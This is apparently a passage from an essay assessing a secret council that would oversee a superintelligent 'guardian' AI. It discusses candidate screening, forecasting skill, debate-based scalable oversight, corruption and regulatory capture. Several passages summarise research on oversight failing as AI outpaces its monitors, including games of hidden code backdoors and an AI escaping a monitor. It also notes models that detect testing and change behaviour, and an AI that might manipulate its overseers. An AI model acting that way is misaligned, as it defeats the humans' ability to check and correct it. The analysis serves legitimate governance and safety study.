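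The popular idea that callous people dominate the top of organisations goes well beyond the evidence. But a weak correlation can still matter when very few people get the job. If callousness has a correlation of 0.1 with whatever makes people leaders, both follow a bell curve, and only the top one person in a thousand becomes a leader, then about 9 per cent of leaders would be more callous than 95 per cent of the population. The research is also mostly about ordinary organisations. Nobody has studied the people who would compete to control a superintelligence, and that much power might attract very different candidates.

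### Screening the candidates

A good test might keep out unfit candidates, meaning those who would use the guardian AI for private ends, even if many of them applied. In this example, the test rejects 80 per cent of unfit candidates and passes 90 per cent of fit ones. These figures are assumptions, chosen to show how much the result depends on who applies.

Suppose first that 5 per cent of candidates are unfit. Of every 1,000 candidates, 10 of the 50 who are unfit pass, as do 855 of the 950 who are fit. About 1.2 per cent of those who pass are therefore unfit, and the chance that a group of seven of them includes at least one unfit person is 1 − 0.988⁷, or about 8 per cent.

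The other rows change the candidates, the test or both. In the fourth row, candidates have learned what the test looks for, and it catches only 40 per cent of the unfit. In the last row, there is no test, and seven people are drawn by lot from a population in which 5 per cent are unfit.

| Candidates | Unfit before the test | Unfit the test catches | At least one unfit steward in seven | Unfit majority |
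|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 5% | 80% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| Slightly more callous than average | 9% | 80% | 14% | Under 0.01% |
| Power-seekers drawn to the office | 30% | 80% | 47% | 0.2% |
| Power-seekers who know the test | 30% | 40% | 83% | 5% |
| A lot, with no test | 5% | None | 30% | 0.02% |

With these numbers, seven people picked at random are safer than seven who applied for an office that attracts the power-hungry and passed a fairly good test. Random selection might still produce honest but incompetent stewards, since the test measures fitness only in this narrow sense. But a proposer who works only on improving the test may be neglecting the more important problem of who applies.

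The example also assumes that the test's errors are independent. If the test has a consistent flaw, such as overrating charming people, it will tend to admit unfit stewards to the same council, and an unfit majority will be more likely than the table shows.

One advantage of secrecy is that people can't compete for an office they have never heard of, so a secret council might draw on candidates of whom only 5 per cent were unfit. But secrecy would also make the test less effective. When a president nominates a judge in public, a former clerk who remembers being bullied by the nominee can come forward, but she can't warn anyone about an appointment she doesn't know about. Suppose secrecy halves the test's success rate to 40 per cent while keeping the unfit at 5 per cent. The chance of at least one unfit steward is then about 21 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for a public office that attracts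 power-seekers.

That comparison favours secrecy only if the candidates don't know about the council. The founders, the AI's engineers and a few officials would know, and they are the people most able to put themselves or their friends forward. If the seats go to insiders who want them, the council belongs in the fourth row, because its members would be as ambitious as candidates in a public contest but face less scrutiny. To avoid this, a proposer would have to bar everyone who knew about the council before its members were chosen, including the people choosing them.

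Harms's rule of consensus would make obstruction by a single steward the main danger. With five stewards and the odds from the fourth row, all five would be unfit only about once in 1,800 times, so an order that served private ends would rarely get through. But at least one would be unfit about 72 per cent of the time, and that steward could block any order, including one to correct the AI, until the others gave him what he wanted. The reference council's majority rule prevents one steward from doing this, but it lets four unfit stewards give any order they like.

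### A public body that picks its own members

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has a publicly known body that combines appointment by the developer with selection by existing members. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described it as five people with no financial stake in the business. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, the length Harms asked for. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), quotes the company's rule that trustees serve for one year and elect future trustees themselves. They consult the company on these choices, according to Anthropic (2026).

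The trustees have distinguished careers in several fields. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) names the chair as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. In July 2026, Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* reported that Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, had joined Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported the October appointment of the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who apparently took the fifth seat.

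The trustees' main power is over Anthropic's board. In 2023 they could elect one of its five directors, and were due to elect three in time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They can now elect and remove a class of directors that forms a majority, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the number at four of seven. The trustees do not direct the AI, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the powers in the filing do not let them dismiss the chief executive directly.

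That majority is less secure than it sounds. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls one of the four seats "trickier" than the rest. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* gives the fullest explanation, but it is a weak source, a machine-edited rewrite of news reports. According to that article, the trust nominates the director but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. The trustees can also lose their majority if a seat is empty. In early October, loops counted three directors from the trust, three from the shareholders and one vacancy, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie.

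The founders and shareholders can also abolish the trust if all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders agree, NPR reports. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a powerful model, the founders and employees could unite to neutralise the trustees. The founders also have 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. According to The Standard, the company justifies this in its filing by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This is the regress again, since the company is vouching for the people who run it.

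Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders helped them hold back the Mythos model for several months. He added that they felt they were ahead of their competitors at the time. The episode shows that the trust and the founders can cooperate, but not whether the trust can restrain the founders when they disagree.

The trust's rules were long hard to examine. Days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the company still had not disclosed them. Even then, outsiders knew who the trustees were and could argue about whether they were the right people. thezvi thinks they look like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The trustees could answer him by appointing an AI safety researcher to the next vacancy, but nobody could raise the same complaint about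 seven stewards whose names were secret.

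## Verifying competence

A council of honest people who don't crave power could still govern badly. Someone assessing a proposed council would need evidence that its stewards judge policy well and that they can tell when the guardian AI's judgments are bad. These are different abilities, since a steward with sound views on epidemics may be unable to find the flaw in a long forecast from a system much more intelligent than she is.

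### Dahl's dozen fields

An assessor could start by giving candidate stewards Dahl's test, which covers a dozen policy areas. Each candidate would state her policies in every area, experts in that area would examine them, and everyone else would judge how well she did.

The test would expose a brilliant virologist who had never thought about banking, and it leaves the verdict to laypeople who have heard the experts' objections. But it detects ignorance better than wisdom, because experts often disagree, and a policy that half of all economists reject may be right. The examiners can also mislead people. Dahl quoted John Kemeny, the mathematician who led the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Kemeny had met scientists who spoke with certainty about things they knew to be only small possibilities.

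If the seven stewards divided up the twelve areas so that none had to master them all, as a proposer might suggest, six of them would follow the seventh on a question about banking, and a unanimous vote would contain only one informed opinion. Candidates would also have to take the test without the guardian AI, because it could write excellent answers for anyone, but in office they would always work with it.

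### Experts as forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested expert judgement more strictly by collecting predictions and comparing them with what happened. He followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years and analysed more than 82,000 predictions, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that the experts rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes for each question, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.

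The experts Philip Tetlock studied were badly overconfident. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), he says that when they were 90 per cent sure of something, it happened about 70 per cent of the time. A gap of that size can make a harmful order look worthwhile. Suppose closing a border does four units of harm and, if it works, prevents five. With a 90 per cent chance of working, it prevents 4.5 units on average and is worth doing, but with a 70 per cent chance it prevents only 3.5, which is less than the harm it does.

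The experts did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts Collins calls truly woeful in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. But neither long experience nor forecasting in their own field made experts more accurate. Their style of thinking did matter. People who drew on many ideas, whom Tetlock calls foxes, beat hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) mentions that Tetlock had to promise the professionals anonymity before they would cooperate, so anyone proposing a council should expect some distinguished candidates to refuse a scored test.

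Later forecasting tournaments are more encouraging for anyone proposing such a council. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, paid five university groups to forecast hundreds of political, economic and military events. It scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70 per cent for an event that happened received a penalty of 0.09 points, and a forecast of 95 per cent for an event that did not happen received about 0.90.

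Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, won every year with volunteers, and Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) explain how in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. Volunteers who reasoned well, kept an open mind and knew more about politics made better forecasts. Training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent, and people who discussed questions in teams of about 10 to 15 beat people working alone. Each year the group put the most accurate 2 per cent, the superforecasters, into elite teams. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, they stayed accurate for two years running, whereas scores due to luck should have slipped back towards the average. More than half of the improvement from training, teams and selection came from removing random inconsistency, not from finding more information.

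Good forecasters therefore exist, and organisers can find them by scoring their forecasts. Even a small council could use them, since Mellers and colleagues cite research in which the average forecast of the five best-ranked people was accurate in a wide range of fields. They also report that people whose forecasts lie closest to the group's average are often among the best, so organisers can identify them before anyone knows the results. But a council that chose stewards for their closeness to the average would consist of people who agree with one another, and would be less likely to include someone who notices what the others miss.

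### Questions that nobody can score

Most tournament questions had an answer within 12 months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*. A steward's most important questions would not be answered that soon. Suppose one steward thinks the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year and another thinks it is 0.1 per cent. The chance of going thirty years without a nuclear war is 74 per cent if the first is right and 97 per cent if the second is. Thirty years without one would therefore favour the second steward by odds of only about 1.3 to 1, even though their estimates differ tenfold.

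In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their views on the risks up to 2100 with their accuracy on the 38 questions that have known answers. The correlations were all close to zero. Accurate forecasters may still be right about the long run, but an assessor could not use their short-run scores to decide whether the worried or the unworried forecasters were more credible.

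These forecasters did poorly on AI, the subject stewards would most need to understand. Across four tests of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists gave them 24.6 per cent. Superforecasters gave only a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. The four results are related, so this is closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

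Skill at short-range forecasting has some value for longer-range questions. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) revisited forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on subjects where expertise had given no short-range advantage. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and the world would probably not change slowly just after a superintelligence appeared.

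Nobody can score the stewards' moral judgements this way, because no later event will settle whether the lives a closure saved were worth the lost harvest.

Secrecy makes even the scorable questions hard to score because, as Open Philanthropy points out, people may be unable to check a forecast if the information they need is not public. The council could score its own forecasts, as intelligence agencies do. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* reports that by 2010, American intelligence employees with top-secret clearance could bet on future events in classified prediction markets. But a council that scored itself would also choose which results to show an assessor. Someone who guesses at random on 20 yes-or-no questions has a 6 per cent chance of getting at least 14 right. If she takes ten such tests and shows only her best score, the chance that it is at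 least 14 rises to 45 per cent.

The stewards can also make their own forecasts come true. If they predict that a government will fall within a year and their guardian AI can bring it down, the government's fall is no evidence of their foresight.

### Judging an adviser that knows more

AI researchers use the term scalable oversight for supervising a system that is more capable than its supervisors. Supervisors cannot redo the system's work, so they have to judge it by the parts they can follow. This is easy for something like the combination of a safe, which is hard to find but simple to check. A plan to contain an epidemic is usually hard both to devise and to check.

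One proposed solution is debate, in which two copies of a strong AI argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes. Experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, and they usually assign it the wrong answer half the time.

The best recent evidence about human judges comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, taking three turns of at most 100 words for each. The judges in the five experiments were 507 people without expertise in the subjects. About half started with a false belief about the general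 topic.

Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Consultancy left it near chance, at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' votes after a debate and gave more weight to confident judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting groups discuss the question afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

Debate helped, but more than four in ten judges still chose the false statement after reading a debate. Judges who were at least 85 per cent confident were right three times out of four, but only about a quarter of judgements were that confident. Stewards could use this by acting only when they were very sure, if they could leave the other three quarters of their decisions unmade.

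Seven stewards reading one guardian AI's briefings are in the same position as the people who heard from a single consultant. Unlike that consultant, a good AI would not defend the wrong answer half the time, so the stewards might decide well, but this would be due to the AI rather than their scrutiny of it. A cleverer adviser does not make scrutiny easier either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate as a result.

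A proposer might give the stewards a weaker but trusted AI to help them judge the guardian. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped weaker AI judges much less reliably than it helped people. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, though the fall could be due to chance. Using seven AI judges instead of three made no significant difference.

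Part of the explanation may be how judges use criticism. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong AI solve programming and logic problems and then defend its answer, with or without a critic, before a weaker AI judged whether the answer was correct. In three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. One of these judges could solve only 12.5 per cent of the logic puzzles alone, compared with 62.5 per cent for the stronger model.

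In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken, and took its objections on trust. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A computer can also check answers to these problems, whereas nobody can check a policy that way. Still, the results suggest an audit that an assessor could adapt for stewards. The assessor would test, before anyone relies on a critic, whether it is better than the judge at spotting errors and whether the judge will verify its claims.

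The best format also depends on how weak the judge is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers who worked through their disagreement together helped the weakest judges more than a debate did, by 6.3 per cent on average, but slightly stronger judges did better with the debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), experimenters weakened an AI judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, and one more round of rebuttal almost made up for the loss.

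### When the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight weakens as the overseen system pulls ahead. They used the rating system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points below her opponent should win about one game in eleven. Their AI models played four games that imitate oversight:

- In Debate, a judge tries to pick the right answer after hearing two AIs argue.
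- In Mafia, villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another tries to find it.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

Engels and colleagues then calculated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which supervised a stronger one still, and so on. The success rate was 51.7 per cent in Debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. The rates were lower for stronger systems.

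These are simplified games between models from 2025, and the ratings came from the public's preferences among chatbots, a rough measure of intelligence. Nobody knows how many points would separate seven people from a superintelligence. Still, the success rates ranged from about a tenth to about half, depending on the game, and that range matters for a veto council. In the earlier example of one disastrous order in a hundred, stewards who caught half the disasters were worth having, but stewards who caught a tenth did more harm than good.

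An assessor could measure how often the stewards catch errors by having independent engineers plant some in the AI's briefings. If the stewards caught all of 29 planted errors, the assessor could be fairly confident that they miss fewer than one in ten, since stewards who missed one in ten would have less than a 5 per cent chance of catching all 29. But engineers can plant only the kinds of error they can think of, and a superintelligence may make others.

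Testing the AI directly would not rule out the patient deceiver described earlier. Researchers have found that AI models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and that some then behave differently. A guardian AI might also deliberately manipulate the stewards.

### Seven votes or one

A proposer could accept that individual stewards make mistakes and rely on the majority to correct them, which again appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose each of the seven is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that exactly four are right is 35 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3³, or 22.7 per cent, because there are 35 ways to choose four stewards from seven. The chances for five, six and seven are 31.8, 24.7 and 8.2 per cent. These add up to about an 87 per cent chance that the majority is right.

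If all seven members rely on one briefing that is right 70 per cent of the time, they are right or wrong together, and the council's accuracy falls back to 70 per cent. The table adds a council that relies on the briefing for half its questions, and compares these councils with a public of 1,001 voters.

| Who votes | What they rely on | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Seven stewards, each right 70% of the time | Their own separate evidence | 87% |
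| The same stewards | One briefing for half the questions | 79% |
| The same stewards | One briefing for every question | 70% |
| 1,001 voters, each right 55% of the time | Their own separate evidence | Over 99.9% |
| 1,001 voters, each right 55% of the time on average | Shared news that misleads them on a quarter of questions | 75% |

In the last row, each voter is right 60 per cent of the time when the news is accurate and 40 per cent of the time when it misleads. The news is accurate three times in four, so each voter is still right 55 per cent of the time on average. But the majority of a crowd this size is almost always right when the news is accurate and almost always wrong when it misleads, so it is right only three times in four. Voters who read the same newspapers and follow the same parties are more like the voters in this row than those in the row above. If each voter were right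 only 45 per cent of the time on some technical question, the majority of 1,001 independent voters would almost always be wrong.

The stewards' independence is at least as doubtful. Mellers and colleagues write that when forecasters all look at the same information, it is "as if there is only one forecaster". Discussion can make the problem worse. Carro and colleagues studied AI judges that were outvoted in panels of seven. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time, but a wrong one only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent, so discussion moved the judges towards the truth.

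Discussion helped human teams in the forecasting tournaments, probably because their members brought different information. The stewards could keep some of that benefit by getting information from separate sources and writing down their votes before they talk. But they would need sources other than the guardian AI, and there may be none as good on its specialist subjects.

### The argument from diversity

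The political theorist Hélène Landemore bases her defence of democracy on group deliberation rather than on counting independent votes. In Rost's summary, a group of people who think in different ways and deliberate together does better than individual experts, however capable. Landemore argues that including many people is the simplest way to bring many ways of thinking into a decision.

Suppose seven virologists with the same training are planning to contain an epidemic. They settle on closing the border for three months because none of them can see how to improve the plan. People with different experience could improve it. A ferry captain might point out that her crew could test passengers during the crossing, and a farmer might add that the harvest needs foreign workers for only five weeks.

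Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem based on this idea in 2004. They imagined a large pool of problem-solvers who rank solutions the same way. Each is fairly able but sometimes gets stuck, and someone in the pool can improve any solution short of the best. Under these and a few other conditions, a large enough group picked at random will almost certainly outperform a group of the best individuals, who tend to think alike and so get stuck in the same places.

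The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that Hong and Page's theorem proves very little. Its assumptions guarantee that a large enough random group contains someone who can improve any imperfect solution, while the group of "best" individuals amounts to many copies of one person who sometimes gets stuck. The random group wins because the assumptions in effect rule out its failure, so the theorem doesn't show how a real assembly would perform against a real panel of experts.

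Thompson's criticism weakens the proof more than the idea behind it, and the AI panels that improved only when their members differed give the idea modest support. The assumption that everyone ranks solutions the same way is a bigger problem for politics. The ferry captain's suggestion helps only if the others can see that it is an improvement, and a farmer about to lose his crop may not rank the plans as a nurse does. Diversity can help people find a plan they all prefer if one exists, but otherwise they still have to decide who should bear the loss, and diversity cannot settle that.

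A proposer could borrow Landemore's argument and choose seven very different stewards. That would be better than seven virologists, but seven people can bring only a few kinds of experience, and outsiders could not supply the rest to a council they had never heard of. Rost points out a limit to the democratic argument as well. Landemore compares groups of people with individual people, whose minds work in broadly similar ways, which leaves open whether a diverse public would also do better than a machine with a very different kind of mind.

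### Evidence an assessor could accept

No single test would show that a council was competent, but an assessor could reasonably ask for the evidence in the second column of this table. The third column lists the closest substitute a secret council could provide.

| Ability | Evidence worth accepting | What a secret council could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Policies in a dozen fields, with the experts' objections published | Answers that candidates gave under some other pretext |
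| Forecasting | Complete scores on several hundred questions that outsiders chose | A public record from before the steward's appointment |
| Catching the AI's errors | A high success rate on errors that independent engineers planted | Its own count |
| Voting independently | Separate sources, and votes recorded before discussion | Minutes that nobody outside can compare with events |
| Moral judgement | Published reasons that the people affected can dispute | Nothing comparable |

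Forecasting records are the best evidence in favour of a secret council. If someone has ranked in the top 2 per cent of a public tournament for years, no council could have forged her score, and she could have earned it without knowing that anyone wanted her as a steward. But the score would only be evidence of her skill on short-term questions, before she had a superintelligence advising her. Once she took office, the record would stop, and the public would credit or blame other people for whatever she did.

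A proposer could offer to fill the gap with auditors sworn to secrecy. The dozen-field test alone would need at least twelve experts, more than the reference council has members, and if the stewards picked them, the assessor would be relying on the stewards' judgement to choose the people who check that judgement. Auditors could still count missed errors and score forecasts, but they could not judge for the farmer and the seasonal worker whether a border closure was worth the harm it caused. The stewards could not ask those two for their objections without admitting who had closed the border.

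## Guarding against corruption and capture

A steward can be honest and able when she takes office and go wrong later. She may begin to pursue private ends, which is corruption, or come under the control of somebody she is meant to check or be independent of, which is capture. Her own appetites could lead her astray, as could the people who house the council, outsiders with bribes or threats, and the guardian AI that supplies her information. Governments have safeguards against most of these dangers, but these safeguards usually depend on somebody outside knowing who holds office.

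### Experiments on power

Acton drew his warning about power from history, where it is hard to tell whether holding office corrupted people or whether those who sought it were already corruptible. Experimenters can separate the two explanations by giving people power at random.

The most famous experiment on whether power corrupts is a poor guide. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo assigned 24 male students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University. He stopped the planned two-week study after six days because some guards had become abusive. In 2019 Thibault Le Texier reported from the archives that the experimenters had coached the guards. Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a similar study with 15 men for the BBC and published it in 2006. Their guards were reluctant to use their authority, and the prisoners eventually broke the system down.

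David Kipnis ran a better-controlled experiment in 1972. He asked 28 students to manage workers in a simulated company, and let half of them change the workers' pay, transfer them or dismiss them. The managers with these powers tried to influence their workers more often, thought less of their work and preferred to keep their distance from them, although Kipnis showed all the managers the same output.

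Another well-known finding about power has held up poorly. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked 57 students to write about a time when they had power over someone, or someone had power over them, and then to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. A third of those who had written about having power drew the E so that it looked right to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 per cent of the others. They took this to mean that power makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view. In 2016 a large replication project, Many Labs 3, repeated a related experiment from the same article at about twenty sites and found practically no effect.

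The experiment closest to the situation of a stewardship council is a 2015 study by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues. They made some of their 478 participants leaders, who divided real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could earn more by reducing the total the group received. They did this more often when they had three followers instead of one, and when they had more options. In a second study, with 240 people, those who scored well on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but over time their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

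Someone proposing a council might prefer a 2012 study by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, which found that feeling powerful made people more selfish if being a moral person mattered little to them, and less selfish if it mattered a great deal. But the laboratory part of the study involved only about a hundred undergraduates, and it made them feel powerful with a writing exercise like the one that did poorly in Many Labs 3.

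The evidence supports a modest version of Acton's claim. Some people take more for themselves when they control other people's money, and an honest character only partly protects against this. The evidence comes mostly from students who held a little power for a short time, so an assessor can't use it to predict how a steward would behave after twenty years of directing a superintelligence.

### A ruler with nothing to fear

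Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, and a writer known as cousin_it have debated what would happen if a superintelligence obeyed one person or a few, and how those people would behave with that much power. They exchanged and revised their statements for about a month, until both were willing to publish, though they still disagreed.

Herd thinks most people wish others more good than harm, and that competition makes rulers cruel. A king whose rivals might kill his family has a reason to be ruthless. A ruler whose loyal superintelligence made it impossible to overthrow him would lack that reason, and could be generous while giving up almost nothing. Herd expects such a ruler to become a better person over the years, because people's characters adapt to their circumstances. He still sees a 1 to 10 per cent chance that the person in control would be vicious enough to bring about a truly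 horrible future, and he admits there is little evidence either way.

cousin_it replies that rulers have usually treated people worse the less they had to answer to them. King Leopold II treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time, so his character alone can't explain the difference. Herd could answer that Leopold wanted the Congolese to make him rich, whereas a ruler with a superintelligence would not need anyone's labour. cousin_it's answer to that is that the early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans, and they did not do well either. This example is less decisive than it looks, because settlers did want their land. Neither example shows how a ruler would treat people who had nothing he wanted.

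cousin_it also expects rulers to insist on an AI that never contradicts them, so a ruler who was losing touch with reality would get no warning. One reader of the debate went further and doubted that anything would push such a ruler to improve. People often examine their lives because something has gone wrong, the reader argued, and a ruler who could order any distraction might never get round to it. A three-year-old who received everything he asked for would probably not grow up well. Herd accepted that improvement isn't guaranteed, but said that the ruler needs only enough goodwill to tell the AI to make people's lives better.

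Herd and cousin_it would both prefer that nobody built a superintelligence, or that it followed good values instead of obeying particular people. Neither wants a small elite in charge, and Herd thinks they also agree that not everybody should have an AI capable of taking over the world. They disagree about whether elite control or wide access would be worse. Herd is more afraid of wide access, because a single vicious user could do enormous damage. cousin_it expects defences to improve along with the weapons.

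Even if Herd is right about human nature, his argument gives little support to the reference council, because its stewards would have plenty to fear. Four colleagues can outvote any steward and choose her successor, and she could lose everything if the public found out about the council. Herd thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than a single ruler, because one terrible person could not take full control. But he says this works best if the AI prevents members from gaining anything by struggling for power. The council's AI obeys any four votes, so a member could gain power by putting together a faction of four.

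### Catching a steward who takes bribes or favours herself

Ordinary governments make officials declare what they own, so that anyone can compare an official's house with her salary. They also watch for people who profit from inside knowledge. Suppose a steward sells her airline shares the day before the council closes a border. A stock-market regulator might notice the sale, but he would not know she was connected to the closure, so the sale would look like luck.

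The other stewards could inspect a steward's accounts without revealing the secret, as Plato's citizens could inspect a guardian's storeroom, provided that at least four of them wanted to. But instead of taking money, a corrupt steward might ask the guardian AI to help her son's career or to make life difficult for a journalist she dislikes. Signs of this would include decisions that repeatedly favour one steward's friends, and a steward who prefers to consult the AI alone.

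The best safeguard that could work in secret is probably a permanent record of everything each steward asks the AI to do. Banks similarly log which employees open which customers' accounts. But auditors and a regulator read a bank's log and can act on it, whereas only the stewards and perhaps the people who run the building would read the council's log.

### The people who house the council

Regulatory capture occurs when a public agency starts to serve the industry it regulates. George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A favourable rule can be worth a lot of money to a few companies, so they spend heavily to get it, while each member of the public loses too little to organise against it. Capture doesn't require bribery, because the agency's staff depend on the companies for information, may hope to work for them later, and over time can come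 to see problems as the companies do.

A secret council would be especially exposed to capture because it would depend on a host, probably the AI's developer or a government agency, for its offices, guards, engineers and the computers that run the AI. The host's employees would also be the only people outside the council with whom the stewards could talk honestly about their work. If the host were the developer, and the AI told the stewards that the developer had cut corners on safety, they would be judging people they knew personally.

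OpenAI's safety committee is a small oversight panel whose members are close to the company in this way, though it is public. Fortune (2025) reported that three of its four members also sat on OpenAI's board. The chair, Zico Kolter, was to join the board of the non-profit that controls the company, and could attend meetings of the company's own board without being a member. According to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, the committee can delay or block the release of a new model, but Kolter would not say whether it had ever done so.

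Board members who also oversee safety may know more than an outsider would, and they have more influence. But nobody outside can tell whether their committee has restrained the company or agreed with it. People do know who the members are and what powers they have, so they can at least ask.

The usual safeguards against regulatory capture are a separate budget, a waiting period before officials can join the industry, and critics who complain when an agency becomes lenient. A secret council could have the first two, although nobody outside could enforce them, but it could not have the critics. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests some internal substitutes: a team that measures the risk of catastrophe, separate from the team that manages it; specialised auditors who examine how the project handles risk; and a plan for responding to an internal power grab. These measures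 could operate in secret, and they are better than nothing. But if the host also pays the auditors, they have the same reason as the stewards to avoid upsetting it.

### What four votes would cost

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explain why rulers who answer to few people tend to govern badly. Every ruler has to satisfy the supporters who keep him in power. If he needs millions of them, the cheapest way to satisfy them is to provide things everyone can use, such as safe streets. If he needs only a handful, he can pay them.

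Any four stewards on the reference council are enough to control a decision. Suppose they can spend £400 million on hospitals for a country of 40 million people or divide it among themselves. Each steward, as one citizen, would get about £10 of value from the hospitals, but £100 million from dividing the money. An airline that would gain more than £400 million from an open border could afford to bribe the four with the same amount. If it spread that money over 20 million voters instead, each would get £20, and the airline could not keep that many bribes secret.

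Rulers have often restrained themselves because they needed the people they ruled. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) examines what would happen if AI removed that need. Owners have always depended on workers, and countries on the size and skill of their populations. If AI and robots could do the work and the fighting, he argues, elites would have less reason to pay for public education or to support people who had lost their jobs. He considers this unlikely but disastrous, and thinks competition policy and changes to political institutions could help prevent it.

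Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, made a related argument to interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025. Governments that get their money from oil tend to neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxes, and AI could have the same effect. She also expects the profits from AI to be large enough to buy off many people who might otherwise resist. Elections could continue, with candidates competing to offer the best handouts while a small group decided foreign policy.

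A guardian AI complicates Herd's picture of the secure ruler because it would remove most of the stewards' practical reasons to be kind, along with some of their reasons to be cruel. That would leave their goodwill, which the public could not check.

One advantage of secrecy is that a company can't bribe people it can't find. The stewards of a well-hidden council would meet fewer lobbyists than any minister. But some people would know where to find them, including the host's staff, anyone who had refused a seat, and probably some foreign intelligence services. Anyone who found out could also threaten to expose the council.

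A judge who receives a threat can call the police, and lawyers will notice if her rulings suddenly change. A steward on a secret council can't tell the police what a blackmailer wants from her, but she could tell the other stewards or ask the guardian AI for protection, which a trustworthy AI might provide extremely well. If she keeps quiet, her colleagues' best clue may be that she has reversed her position and can't explain why, and they would still have to find a way to remove her.

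### Capturing the AI instead

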